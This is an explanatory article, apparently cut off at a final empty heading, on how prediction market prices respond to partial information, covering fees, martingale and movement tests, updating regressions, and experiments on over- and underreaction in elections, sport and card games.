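# How prediction markets behave on resolution day and during partial information

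## How a prediction market trades while the outcome is coming in

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as who will win an election or whether inflation will come in above 3%. Betting on elections is centuries old, but the modern form dates from 1988. According to Ballotpedia, three professors at the University of Iowa opened a small market in presidential candidates that year to test whether its prices would predict the result more accurately than polls. Newspapers now quote prediction market prices in their headlines.

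Prediction markets stay open while the outcome is becoming known, so traders keep buying and selling as officials count votes, a team loses its lead, or a statistics office publishes a figure. Evidence that reaches traders before the outcome is certain is called partial information. Economists have long asked whether prices during this period move too far, too little, or as much as the evidence warrants.

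The basic contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026), a guide by the law firm Dechert, gives the example of a trader who pays 75 cents for a contract on more than 8 inches of snow falling in New York on a given day. If 10 inches fall, the trader collects $1, a profit of 25 cents, and the counterparty loses the 25 cents they put up. Every contract needs a buyer and a seller because the exchange takes no position of its own (Diercks, Katz and Wright, *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, 2026). The formal decision that a contract pays $1 or nothing is its resolution, and it follows written rules that the exchange publishes for each contract.

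### Order books and automated market makers

Most real-money exchanges match traders through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. If the best offer to buy is at 60 cents and the best offer to sell is at 64, the 4-cent gap is called the spread. A trader who buys immediately at 64 is called a taker, and one who posts an offer to buy at 61 and waits is called a maker. Many makers are professional firms that post offers on both sides and hope to earn the spread. They can lose money when news arrives. If a team scores while a maker's old offer to sell at 64 is still standing, the fastest taker accepts it, and the maker has sold a contract now worth 70 cents for 64. Makers therefore have a reason to cancel their offers or widen the spread when they expect news. That reduces liquidity, the amount a person can trade without moving the price much, just when information is arriving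 fastest. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) measured the danger from better-informed traders over 41.6 million trades. Spreads on Kalshi, the largest American exchange, were only modestly wider where that danger was greater, because traders bought too many "yes" contracts in markets that mostly ended in "no", which covered the makers' losses.

An automated market maker replaces the list of offers with a formula that always quotes a price. Anyone can trade against it, and each purchase raises the price by a set amount while each sale lowers it. The market's sponsor supplies the money behind the formula and bears its losses. The price changes only when someone trades, so after an announcement the old price stands until somebody acts on the news. How far it then moves depends on how much the first traders are willing to spend. On an obscure question in the middle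 of the night, the quote can be hours out of date. When no one is trading on an order book, it has a very wide spread or no offers at all.

### Where people trade

The two largest venues, Kalshi and Polymarket, both take real money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, approved Kalshi in November 2020. Polymarket began as a cryptocurrency platform, paid the CFTC a $1.4 million penalty in 2022 for running an unregistered market, and agreed in 2025 to buy a licensed exchange, on which it built a separate American venue, Polymarket US. Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026) reports October 2026 trading of $98.15 billion on Kalshi and $14.77 billion on Polymarket US. The latter figure excludes Polymarket's older international venue, which handled about $9 billion in April, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets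 has soared in recent months* (2026). Volume figures can overstate the cash at stake. Pew counts each contract at its $1 face value, so buying a 5-cent contract adds $1 to the volume.

Very little of this trading concerns elections or economic figures. *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) reported that sports contracts and "combos", which bundle several events into one bet, made up about 85% of Kalshi's recent volume, while financial and economic contracts together made up less than 1%. In *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, Radde (2026) calculated that trading on the 2026 US midterms totaled $2.7 billion across the two platforms. A finding about heavily traded basketball contracts may not apply to a contract on the unemployment rate.

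Researchers have used records from two older real-money venues, Betfair and PredictIt. Betfair, a British betting exchange, runs on an order book but quotes odds instead of prices, so decimal odds of 4 correspond to 25 cents. PredictIt, an American political market, long operated under a regulatory exemption that allowed at most 5,000 traders per contract and $850 per trader. Someone who spotted a plainly wrong price on election night could therefore put at most $850 into correcting it. In July 2025, PredictIt (2025) announced the end of the cap on the number of traders and an increase in the cap per trader to $3,500. On Kalshi, the limit for a single market reaches $7 million, according to Diercks and colleagues.

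Manifold gives its users a balance of play money called mana. They trade it largely against an automated market maker and compete for mana profits and reputation. Anyone can write a question, and its author normally decides how it resolves. No real money is at stake, so no firm makes a living by correcting wrong prices.

### Reading a price as a probability

If an event has a 40% chance of happening, a $1 contract on it pays 40 cents on average. Traders who think the chance is higher expect to gain by buying at 40 cents, and those who think it is lower expect to gain by selling. Their trades push the price towards a level where the two sides balance, and people usually read that level as the probability. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, calls this the foundational claim behind the industry's growth. Prices are calibrated if the claim holds on average, so that contracts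 trading at 70 cents pay out 70% of the time.

However, the market price gives more weight to traders who bet more money, and sometimes a few traders bet most of the money. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026), 1% of wallets controlled 68% of the midterm betting on Polymarket. The price can also differ from the probability even when every trader is well informed.

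Fees are the simplest. Under the rates that Polymarket applied until 20 November 2026, a taker paid

fee = C × r × p × (1 − p),

where C is the number of contracts, p the price, and r a rate that depends on the topic (0.04 for politics, 0.07 for cryptocurrency, zero for geopolitics). An older Kalshi schedule, *Trading Fees*, uses the same formula with a general rate of 0.07 and rounds up. The fee is largest at 50 cents, where a political contract costs the taker 1 cent extra, and it nearly vanishes close to 0 or 1.

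Takers pay the spread as well as the fee. In the earlier order book, with offers to buy at 60 cents and sell at 64, a taker charged the political rate pays almost 65 cents to buy and receives about 59 for selling. A taker who puts the probability between 59% and 65% has no reason to trade. News that shifts informed opinion from 60% to 64% can therefore leave the price unchanged, unless the makers, who pay no fee, move their offers. Researchers usually take the midpoint of the two best offers, here 62 cents, as the market's probability, but this is a convention and can be a few points off.

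Attitudes to risk also affect prices. A business that would suffer from a tariff may knowingly pay 35 cents for a contract worth 30, as insurance. Other people enjoy a long shot and overpay for it. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that cheap ones won far less often than their buyers needed to break even after fees, while expensive ones did better. Economists call this overpricing of unlikely outcomes and underpricing of likely ones favourite-longshot bias.

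The last reason is that a contract locks up money until it pays. At an interest rate of 4% a year, a dollar that is certain to arrive in six months is worth about 98 cents today, so a contract can trade at 98 cents even when traders have no doubt it will pay. The discount is smaller if the venue pays interest on open positions. It also shrinks as payment approaches, and is negligible for a game that ends tonight.

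### An election contract from the morning to the payout

An imaginary contract pays $1 if the challenger wins a race for governor. On the morning of the vote, the challenger leads by a point in the last polls, and the contract trades at 55 cents. Everyone has the same polls, but the two campaigns also have private surveys and early reports on turnout, which they may keep quiet or leak selectively. During the day, news organisations interview voters leaving the polling stations and hold back the results that point to a winner, so for some hours a small group of analysts has evidence that other traders lack.

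Voting ends at 8 p.m. The ballots already cast determine the outcome, but nobody knows it yet, so from now on only people's information changes. In a football match, by contrast, the result is still undecided at half-time. The interviews become public and slightly favour the challenger, and the contract rises to 58.

At 8.40 the first counties report, with a tenth of the expected vote. The incumbent leads by 56% to 44%. Some traders look only at the total and sell the challenger's contract, which drops to 45. But these counties are rural, and four years earlier the incumbent took 60% of the vote there while winning 51% in the state as a whole. If the same 4-point loss repeats everywhere, the incumbent finishes with 47% and the challenger wins. The benchmark probability is the probability that the public evidence supports at a given moment, estimated without looking at the market price. Here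 it has risen to perhaps 70%, even though the price has fallen.

During an election count, some people know much more than others. Everyone can see the published totals, but local officials also know how many ballots they still have to count. Television analysts and some traders interpret the totals with models that compare each county with its own past results. People with faster data feeds see new totals a few seconds before everyone else.

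By 11 p.m. the large cities have reported, the challenger leads, and the price is 96. Half an hour later a news organisation's decision desk, the team that declares winners, concludes that the incumbent cannot catch up and calls the race. The desk knew a few minutes before its audience did. Traders with similar models may have reached the same conclusion an hour earlier. If so, the call moves the price very little, say to 99.

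In the weeks after an election, officials check the returns, add late ballots, hold a recount if the margin is small enough, and certify the result. Almost everyone agrees on who won, but the winner's contract still trades a cent below its full payout because traders' money is locked up and there is a slight chance that a recount or a court will reverse the outcome.

The contract then resolves according to its rules, which may rely on the certified result, agreement among several news organisations, or the swearing-in. Depending on the rules, winners may collect within a day or wait two months. Someone who has read the rules closely can know more about the payout than someone who knows only who won, and traders sometimes dispute what the wording requires. Sports contracts go through the whole sequence faster. On the Kalshi game contracts that Moshrefi studied, trading closes when the game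 ends, and only the administrative settlement comes later.

### Four kinds of news

Much of the evidence on live prices comes from sport, because games produce a steady stream of public news and there are many of them to study. In basketball, each basket shifts the chances a little, and the score is a complete public record of the points so far. Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, matched Kalshi prices with the play-by-play record of 1,438 professional basketball games, which gave them 409,512 minute-by-minute observations. With that many games, a researcher can estimate a benchmark probability from how often teams in a similar position went on to win.

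A vote count is also a stream of information, but a biased one, because votes are not counted in random order. Small counties often finish before large ones, and some places count postal votes first while others count them last. A prepared reader can partly predict which way the running total will lean, and the right response to a lead depends on where it comes from. The benchmark is also harder to estimate than in basketball, because elections are rare, and counting rules and voters' habits change between them.

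An inflation figure comes out as a single number at a scheduled minute. Kalshi lists contracts on whether such a figure will exceed each of a series of thresholds, for example whether consumer prices in March 2025 rose more than 2.5% over the year. Only a few officials should have the number before the release. After it, each contract should go to about $1 or about zero in one step, which leaves almost no time for trading on partial information about the figure. But the figure is only partial information about the central bank's next interest-rate decision, and the prices of contracts on that decision show how traders weigh it.

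The fourth case is an unscheduled event, such as a resignation, a military strike, a leaked document or a company's surprise announcement. Makers cannot withdraw their offers in advance because they do not know when the news will come. The first report may be false, so traders have to judge the source and the event at the same time, and they seldom have enough similar cases to estimate a benchmark. Some people may also have known about the event beforehand. Bartlett found that informed trades moved prices more in "single-name" markets than in broad-based ones.

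### Overreaction, underreaction and mispricing

Suppose news lifts the benchmark probability from 50% to 60%. If the price goes from 50 to 66 cents, it has overreacted, and part of the move tends to reverse. If it goes only to 55 cents, it has underreacted and tends to keep rising after the news is public, a predictable movement that economists call drift. A price can rise on all good news and still underreact every time. Angelini and De Angelis stress that moving in the right direction is a much weaker test than moving by the right amount.

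Mispricing is the gap between the price and the benchmark probability at a given moment. It can exist without news, as when a long shot is 3 cents too expensive all day. Overreaction to news can also reduce mispricing. Suppose a contract trades at 45 cents when the benchmark is 50%. If news raises the benchmark by 10 points and the price by 15 cents, the price has overreacted but now matches the benchmark of 60%.

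All three definitions depend on a benchmark that nobody observes directly. Researchers estimate it from past games or counts, but traders may have seen something the estimate leaves out, such as a star player limping, so a price move that looks too large may be correct. Researchers use formal tests to try to tell correct moves from mistaken ones by checking whether prices afterwards move in a predictable direction, since a move that was correct given what traders knew doesn't help predict later ones.

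## What a correct price path looks like and how overreaction is tested

Suppose a contract on a challenger's victory trades at 30 cents, and 30% is the correct probability. A county then reports unusually high turnout. In similar past races, turnout was this high in 60% of the races the challenger won and 20% of the races the challenger lost. Out of 1,000 such races, the challenger would win 300, 180 of them with high turnout, and lose 700, 140 of them with high turnout. The challenger therefore wins 180 of the 320 high-turnout races, so the correct new price is about 56 cents.

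Bayes' rule reaches the same number in one line. It takes the old odds, meaning the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (30/70) × 3 = 1.29.

Odds of 1.29 to 1 are a probability of 56%.

If the price jumps to 75 cents, it has moved 45 points when the evidence supported 26, or 1.7 times as far as it should. Either of two mistakes could produce that jump. Traders may have treated high turnout as seven times likelier under a win, when it was only three times likelier. Or they may have read the evidence correctly but forgotten that the challenger began as the underdog. They would then have started from even odds, which also give 75% when multiplied by 3. Psychologists call this second mistake base-rate neglect. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement,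 Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, model the two mistakes separately. They find that, over time, someone who exaggerates each piece of evidence becomes too certain, while someone who keeps forgetting earlier evidence changes their mind a lot and never becomes certain enough.

### Why a correct price has no predictable next move

Before the county reports, nobody knows which way the price will go. With probability 32% the turnout is high, and the correct price rises to 56 cents. With probability 68% it is ordinary, and the correct price falls to just under 18 cents, because the challenger wins only 120 of those 680 races. The average of the two prices, weighted by their probabilities, is 30 cents, which is where the contract already trades. This holds for any evidence. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale and write it as

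E[p(t+1) | everything known at time t] = p(t),

where p(t) is the price at time t and E is the average over everything that could happen next.

Traders have a reason to enforce this. If they knew that high turnout would send the price to 75 cents, the average next price would be 36 cents, and anyone could buy at 30 and expect to gain 6. Their buying would raise the price before the report, and selling at 75 would lower it afterwards. In *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted 2015), Samuelson deduced from a general model that past price changes do not help predict the next one.

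Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, is more cautious. Correctly calculated probabilities provably form a martingale, but a market price balances buyers and sellers who each judge the evidence in their own way. Aldous knows of no satisfactory argument that such a price must behave like a calculated probability, and therefore treats the claim as a hypothesis to check against data. Sims (1980), in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, notes that even competitive asset prices need not be martingales. For example, interest makes the price of a contract that is certain to pay a dollar rise predictably towards a dollar.

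The martingale property concerns the average next move, which can differ from the most likely one. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and has an even chance of making one in each of the three remaining weeks. His contract starts at 12.5 cents. If he avoids a gaffe each week, it rises to 25, then 50, then 100 cents, and each rise is correct because the price could have fallen to zero that week. Likewise, a contract at 95 cents will usually rise slightly and occasionally collapse, so a steady climb is weak evidence of drift.

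### Beaten favourites and wild swings

People often take a beaten favourite as proof that the market was wrong. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, calculated how often correct probabilities produce one. Take a contest between two teams that both start below 90%. If a team's price starts at p and moves in small steps, it reaches 90 cents with probability p/0.9, since a trader who buys at p and plans to sell at 90 must break even on average. One in ten of the teams that get there then lose. Adding the two teams together, the chance that the eventual loser was at some point a 90% favourite is

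(1 − 0.9)/0.9 = 1/9, or about 11%.

If prices are correct, the chance that the losing side's price reaches x at some point is 1/x − 1, for any x above the favourite's starting price. That gives 25% for 80 cents, 5% for 95 cents and 1% for 99 cents. When prices move in jumps, as they do after a goal, these figures are upper limits. Traders favoured Donald Trump for part of election night in 2020 before Joe Biden won, but that reversal alone does not show that they were wrong.

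Large swings are also normal. In a match between equal teams, the home team wins unless it loses the second half by more than it won the first. Its chance of winning at half-time therefore equals the percentile of its first-half result among all possible results for a half. Percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so a correct half-time price is as likely to lie between 0 and 10 cents as between 45 and 55. In 30 baseball games that began near 50 cents, Aldous found halfway prices from 7 to 93 cents. The spread was roughly as predicted, although 21 of the 30 prices lay between 25 and 75 cents, compared with the 15 expected from an even spread.

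In a crowded nomination race, several candidates should also rise and then fall back. If every candidate starts below 20 cents, on average five of them should reach 20 cents at some point, and all but the eventual winner must then fall. Commentators on the 2012 Republican race thought it remarkable that so many candidates rose and fell, but few considered how many to expect.

### The updating regression

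A more direct check compares the price with the benchmark minute by minute. Angelini and De Angelis write p for the price, q for the benchmark probability and Δ for a change over one minute, and estimate

Δp = a + β × Δq + controls + error.

The regression finds the slope β that best fits thousands of pairs of changes. If β is 1, prices move one-for-one with the benchmark. A slope below 1 indicates underreaction and a slope above 1 overreaction. The jump from 30 to 75 cents would by itself give a slope of 1.7.

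The benchmark has to be independent of the live price. Angelini and De Angelis use a model to estimate each team's chance of winning from the pre-game price, the score, the time left and similar facts. They fit the model on four-fifths of the games and apply it to the remaining fifth, rotating until they have covered every game. Otherwise, the model's estimates could partly reflect the results they are supposed to predict.

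Random errors in the benchmark pull the slope towards zero. If they account for a quarter of the variance of Δq, a market that responds perfectly shows a slope of 0.75, because prices do not respond to those errors. Systematic errors can push the slope either way. If a star player goes off injured just as the opponents score, the price falls further than a model that leaves out injuries predicts, which can look like overreaction.

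Stale quotes also lower the slope. If nobody has traded or revised an offer since the last basket, Δp is zero while Δq is not, so inactivity looks like underreaction. A mismatch between the clocks of the price and score feeds has a similar effect. Angelini and De Angelis estimated a slope of 0.64, and it never rose above 0.7 when they reran the regression without stale quotes, without wide spreads and with four other benchmark models.

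Researchers can also do without a benchmark model. Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton (2022), in *Informational efficiency and behaviour within in-play prediction markets*, took a moment when major news arrives cleanly, the first goal of a football match, and compared the price afterwards with the final result. They estimated

outcome − price = c + d × price + error,

where the outcome is 1 or 0. If prices are correct, c and d are both zero. However, this method needs far more data, because each match supplies only one outcome. They used 1,004 matches, and with that many even contests the typical random error in the average outcome is still about 1.6 percentage points.

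### The drift test

If the slope is below 1 because traders are slow, prices should catch up later. If the only problem is a noisy benchmark, they should not. To find out, Angelini and De Angelis define a gap,

gap = Δq − Δp,

and use it to predict how the price changes over the next h minutes:

p(t+h) − p(t) = a + ρ × gap + error.

A positive ρ means that prices later move to close the gap. After good news, a positive gap followed by a further rise is drift, and a negative gap followed by a fall is the reversal of an overreaction. When the challenger's price jumped 45 points to 75 cents, the benchmark rose by 26 points, so the gap was −19. With a ρ of 0.5, the price should then fall by about 9.5 points.

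New events also move prices during those minutes. Angelini and De Angelis therefore ran a second version that subtracts the later change in the benchmark:

[p(t+h) − p(t)] − [q(t+h) − q(t)] = a + ρ × gap + error.

They call this the stronger test, but unlike in the simpler version, errors in the benchmark can look like drift. Suppose the price correctly stays at 50 cents while the benchmark wrongly rises to 54% for one minute and then returns to 50%. In the minute of the error, the gap is 4 points. Afterwards the price changes by 0 and the benchmark by −4, so the left side of the equation is also 4. In the minute when the benchmark returns to 50%, the gap is −4 and no further change follows. A regression on these data would give a ρ of 0.5, even though the price was always correct. The simpler version correctly gives zero here, so drift is more convincing when it appears in both tests.

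Errors in the price distort both versions. If the best offers are to buy at 60 cents and to sell at 64, trades can bounce between the two prices even when nothing has happened, and each 4-cent "rise" soon reverses. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) builds an artificial market like this, in which recorded price changes are predictable even though the true value is not. The market is designed to catch forecasting methods whose apparent profit comes only from the bounce. Using the midpoint of the two best offers removes most of the problem, though the midpoint can jump when a single maker withdraws an offer.

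### The movement test

The movement test of Augenblick and Rabin uses only the prices themselves. A price that keeps changing should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. They measure movement by squaring each price change and adding up the squares until resolution. If prices are correct,

expected sum of squared changes = p(1 − p),

where p is the starting price as a fraction of a dollar. For a contract that starts at 50 cents, the expected sum is 0.25.

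Suppose a contract pays $1 if two coin tosses both land heads, so it starts at 25 cents. Half the time the first toss is tails and the price falls to zero, a squared change of 0.0625. Otherwise the price rises to 50 cents and then goes to $1 or zero, and the squared changes total 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The average of the two totals is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, derive the same result from variance, the average squared distance from the mean. When the price is p, a payoff of 1 or 0 has a variance of p(1 − p). The price moves from p to the payoff in steps. The steps of a martingale are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to p(1 − p). The expected sum of squared price changes is therefore the same whether news arrives all at once or in a hundred pieces.

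Overreaction raises the sum of squared price changes because the price has to move back. If the 30-cent contract goes to 75 cents on high turnout, and traders price it correctly otherwise, the expected sum is 0.264 instead of 0.21, about a quarter too much. Gradual adjustment lowers the sum. A single 10-point jump adds 0.01, while two 5-point steps in the same direction add a total of 0.005. The movement ratio is the observed sum divided by the sum expected from correct prices, so a ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement.

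A single contract is weak evidence because individual paths vary enormously. For a path that starts at 50 cents, Augenblick and Rabin show that the sum exceeds 5 at most 5% of the time if prices are correct. A sharper argument lowers that cutoff to 2.69, and their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is about 1.31, which is still five times the expected sum. To reach 1.31, the price would have to swing between 30 and 70 cents about eight times. A single path can never be rejected for moving too little, since some correct processes produce almost no movement. Researchers therefore pool contracts. The paper recommends a combined sum of at least 3, which takes about a dozen contracts starting at 50 cents.

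Noise in the price looks like overreaction. Random errors with variance σ² add 2σ² to each squared price change on average. Over 150 one-minute readings, an error of 1 cent adds 0.03 to the sum, or 12% of its expected value for an even contest. Taking a reading every ten minutes cuts that to about 1%. Augenblick and Rabin studied more than 7 million Betfair prices from live sport and found a ratio of 1.046. It fell to 1.012 when they dropped very small trades, so most of the apparent excess was probably noise. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to the beliefs of AI agents, found that noise can make even a rational agent appear to overreact.

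The movement test also misses some errors. If traders slept through election night and the price went straight from 50 cents to a dollar in the morning, the sum would be 0.25, the correct value. Overreaction early in a contract's life can also cancel out later underreaction. Excess movement is a tendency to revert towards 50 cents, so a mistaken move that starts at exactly 50 shows up only in the price changes that follow.

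### Testing the price and the benchmark together

A slope of 0.8 in the updating regression means either that traders underreact or that the benchmark is wrong, but the slope alone doesn't show which. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, and it can arise even with good data. In the basketball study, the benchmark and the live price each had an average squared error of 0.164, so there is no obvious reason to treat either as correct.

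The movement test also assumes that the price is a probability, undistorted by fees or attitudes to risk. That assumption holds better for some contracts than for others. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket varies with the subject and with the time left until resolution.

Sport is the best place to run the updating regression because researchers can build a benchmark from thousands of past games, but even professional benchmarks have flaws. FanGraphs, a baseball statistics site, bases its live probabilities on how often teams won from similar positions in roughly the previous ten years. Over 11,753 games, Augenblick and Rabin found a movement ratio of 0.93, which means these probabilities moved slightly too little. They point out that very narrow categories leave a model few past games to average, while broad ones can make it discard information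 that it used a moment earlier.

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner used their formula for beaten favourites to check the live win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN publishes. The probabilities for 1,832 American football games fitted the formula well. In 8,261 basketball games, however, the losing team's probability had come close to 100% more often than the formula predicts. If ESPN's model overreacts to baskets, a researcher who used it as the benchmark would wrongly conclude that a correct market underreacts.

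Elections are too rare to provide much data. Even contracts on fifty states provide far fewer than fifty independent samples, because a single polling error can affect them all. How prices should respond to an early lead also depends on the composition of the uncounted vote, which no one can observe.

A dispute over election forecasts shows the difficulty. Taleb (2017), in *Election Predictions as Martingales*, argued that a forecaster's probabilities must behave like martingale prices, or others could profit by trading against them. When much can still change before the vote, the probability should stay close to 50%, and Taleb thought FiveThirtyEight's forecasts swung too much. *Election predictions are arbitrage-free* (2019) replied that whether they swung too much depends on how much public opinion can still move. Traders can measure how much a share price fluctuates, but nobody can observe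 a candidate's true support, and the forecasts may have allowed for as much movement as the polls had shown. I find the reply persuasive on that point, because large swings cannot settle the argument without an agreed figure for the remaining uncertainty.

### What the theories predict

Economic theory gives reasons to expect prices to adjust fully to news, adjust slowly or overreact, and Angelini and De Angelis draw on all three traditions. The classic case for full adjustment is Eugene Fama's 1970 review *Efficient Capital Markets*, which argues that traders compete to act on public news, so prices absorb it at once and later price changes can't be predicted from it.

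Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices cannot reflect all information if it is costly to gather, because if they did, nobody would earn anything by gathering it. Later work identified limited attention as another reason prices may lag. Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet (2009) found that investors responded less promptly to company earnings announced on Fridays, and David Hirshleifer, Sonya Lim and Siew Hong Teoh (2009) found the same on days with many other announcements. Trading costs also slow price adjustment, because they make small pricing errors unprofitable to correct.

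The arguments for overreaction are psychological. In a 1998 model by Kent Daniel, David Hirshleifer and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, investors are overconfident about their private information and push prices too far. Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer (2012) proposed that people give too much weight to whatever stands out. On election night, the running total on television stands out far more than the list of counties still to report.

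| Theory | Slope β | After the news | Movement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adjustment | 1 | No predictable move | 1 |
| Gradual adjustment | Below 1 | Drift | Below 1 |
| Overreaction to vivid news | Above 1 | Reversal | Above 1 |

The same market can also overreact to some news and underreact to other news. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, in experiments as well as in betting and financial markets. Traders might then overreact to the first small county's results and underreact to the batch of votes that decides the race. A regression that pools weak and strong news could produce a slope close to 1, so researchers need to estimate the response to each separately.

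## Experiments with known signals and with prices pushed at random

Some experimenters create the evidence themselves and tell people exactly how likely it is under each outcome. Bayes' rule then gives the correct probability, so the experimenters don't have to estimate a benchmark. Others have moved a market's price when there was no news, to see how long the error lasted.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

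The finding that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence first came from a card game, which Augenblick and colleagues ran in March 2021 with 500 people recruited online. A computer chose one of two decks, green or purple, with equal probability. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck held, saw one card from the chosen deck, and stated the probability that it came from each deck. If 55% of the green deck is spades and 55% of the purple deck is diamonds, a spade should raise the probability of green from 50% to 55%. The researchers used 16 strengths of evidence, from decks with 50.5% of one suit to decks with 95%.

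Almost everyone moved in the right direction. On average, they went too far when the correct answer was below 60% and not far enough when it was above about 67%. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76,

where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The curve crosses from overreaction to underreaction where the correct answer is 64%. A card of that strength is 1.8 times as likely to come from one deck as from the other.

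| Correct probability | Answer on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 52.5% | 53.8% |
| 55% | 56.5% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 83% |

Earlier experimenters had mostly reported underreaction, probably because they had not tried weak evidence. In the comparable studies that Daniel Benjamin surveyed in 2019, the correct answer was never below 60%.

The challenger's contract trades at 30 cents. High turnout, which is three times as likely with a win as with a loss, should raise the price to 56 cents, but people who misjudge evidence as the curve predicts would raise it only to about 52.5. A minor report that is 1.1 times as likely with a win should add 2 cents, and they would add just over 3. The second mistake is larger relative to the correct price change, but it is only about 1 cent, which is less than the spread in many markets, so it may well persist.

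Small reports usually arrive several at a time. Three cards shown together moved participants less than one card that carried the same total information. Results from several small counties, reported together, might therefore move traders too little, even if each county's result alone would have moved them too much. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because everyone saw the single cards first and may have grown more cautious by the time they saw three together.

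The 64% crossing point is specific to this task. It was 61% with decks of 337 cards and 68% with decks of 1,665, although the proportions were practically the same. The errors shrank with practice. Over 12 rounds, the average weight that participants put on weak evidence fell by about 0.07 a round toward the correct weight of 1. People who did better on a short test of reflective thinking erred less in both directions. Little money was at stake, since the researchers drew only five participants to receive a bonus of $10 or $100. Professional traders have more practice and more to lose, so their errors are probably smaller than those in the table.

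### Why the error changes direction

Augenblick and colleagues observe that people often know which way news points but have only a rough idea of how much it should matter. Suppose someone hears that a candidate did well in a poll but cannot tell how informative the poll is. They might sensibly treat it as news of average strength, which means overreacting if the poll was weak and underreacting if it was strong. Someone with a partial idea of the poll's strength will still shade their estimate of it towards the average, so the error is smaller but in the same direction.

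Participants made the same misjudgement when the researchers sold cards instead of giving them away. Most bought at least one card that was too weak to be worth its price. When the cards were highly informative and the best choice was to buy three, 81% bought fewer.

The explanation applies only if people notice the news and understand its direction. If the direction is unclear, the researchers expect people to change their beliefs too little. On election night, the direction can be the hardest part to understand. In the imaginary governor's race, traders who sold the challenger's contract on the first rural returns mistook good news for the challenger for bad news, an error the card experiment does not help explain.

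Other experiments suggest that whether people underreact or overreact depends on the task as well as on the strength of the evidence. In Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, participants underreacted when they used a signal to infer a hidden state, but overreacted when they used the same signal to forecast a future outcome. A vote count resembles the inference task, because the votes have already been cast, while a football match resembles the forecasting task. If the difference carries over to markets, prices should underreact more during a count than during a match.

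Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, show how the pattern can break down. The strength of a signal usually depends on several features, and people may neglect more than one. Someone who neglects one feature can become too sensitive to another, and then overreact to both weak and strong signals. A partial vote count has many such features, including the number of ballots, where they came from, how people cast them and how the area voted last time. A trader who focuses on the size of the lead and neglects where the votes came from could overreact even to a large batch of votes.

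### From card games to market prices

To get closer to real news, Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning at different points in a hypothetical professional game. For example, a fan might give an estimate when the team leads by one point with two minutes left, and another after it scores and leads by three. The same basket is much stronger evidence in the fourth quarter than in the first. Compared with an outside statistical model, fans on average overreacted in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth, with the switch coming in the third. The fans weren't given numbers to calculate with, so the pattern isn't just a product of difficult arithmetic, though it does depend on the outside model being right.

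The researchers then looked for the pattern in Betfair prices for about 260,000 sporting events. They could not observe how strong each piece of news was, so they used the time left as a proxy, since news late in a game usually settles more. They also applied the movement test separately to each part of a game. Within each part, the expected sum of squared price changes should equal the expected fall in p(1 − p), the remaining uncertainty. By this standard, prices moved too much early in games and generally too little late in games.

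An earlier version of the analysis, from 2023, gives the sizes for about 21,000 events. Augenblick and colleagues divided each game into 24 stretches and estimated

average movement = constant + slope × average fall in uncertainty.

If prices were correct, the constant would be 0 and the slope would be 1. In basketball the constant was 0.0018 and the slope was 0.81. In football, American football, baseball and ice hockey the slopes ranged from 0.89 to 0.95, and every constant was above zero. Across the sports, prices typically moved by about the right amount in stretches where the expected movement was equivalent to a single 12-point change. They moved too much in quieter stretches and too little in busier ones.

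The evidence for underreaction late in games is stronger than the evidence for overreaction early on, because noise inflates measured movement and so cannot explain why prices moved too little. With about seven price changes per stretch in the basketball data, random errors of 1.1 cents in each price would be enough to produce the whole constant of 0.0018. The researchers kept at most one price a minute and dropped very small trades to limit this, but errors of that size could easily remain.

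The last test used options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. These are in effect bets on the index's value on a fixed date, and their prices imply a probability for each range of values. From 1996 to 2018, these probabilities moved too much until about ten trading days before the date, then moved by the right amount or too little. The slope was 0.68, or 0.73 after an adjustment for investors' dislike of risk. Professionals trade these options in large amounts, so small stakes and inexperience cannot be the whole explanation.

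However, time left is an imperfect proxy for the strength of news. Liquidity, the mix of traders and how closely they follow the market can all change as the end approaches, and any of these could affect how prices respond. The market results fit the theory but do not show that it explains them, and not all studies of prices after goals, which are strong news, find underreaction.

### When each trader knows only part of the answer

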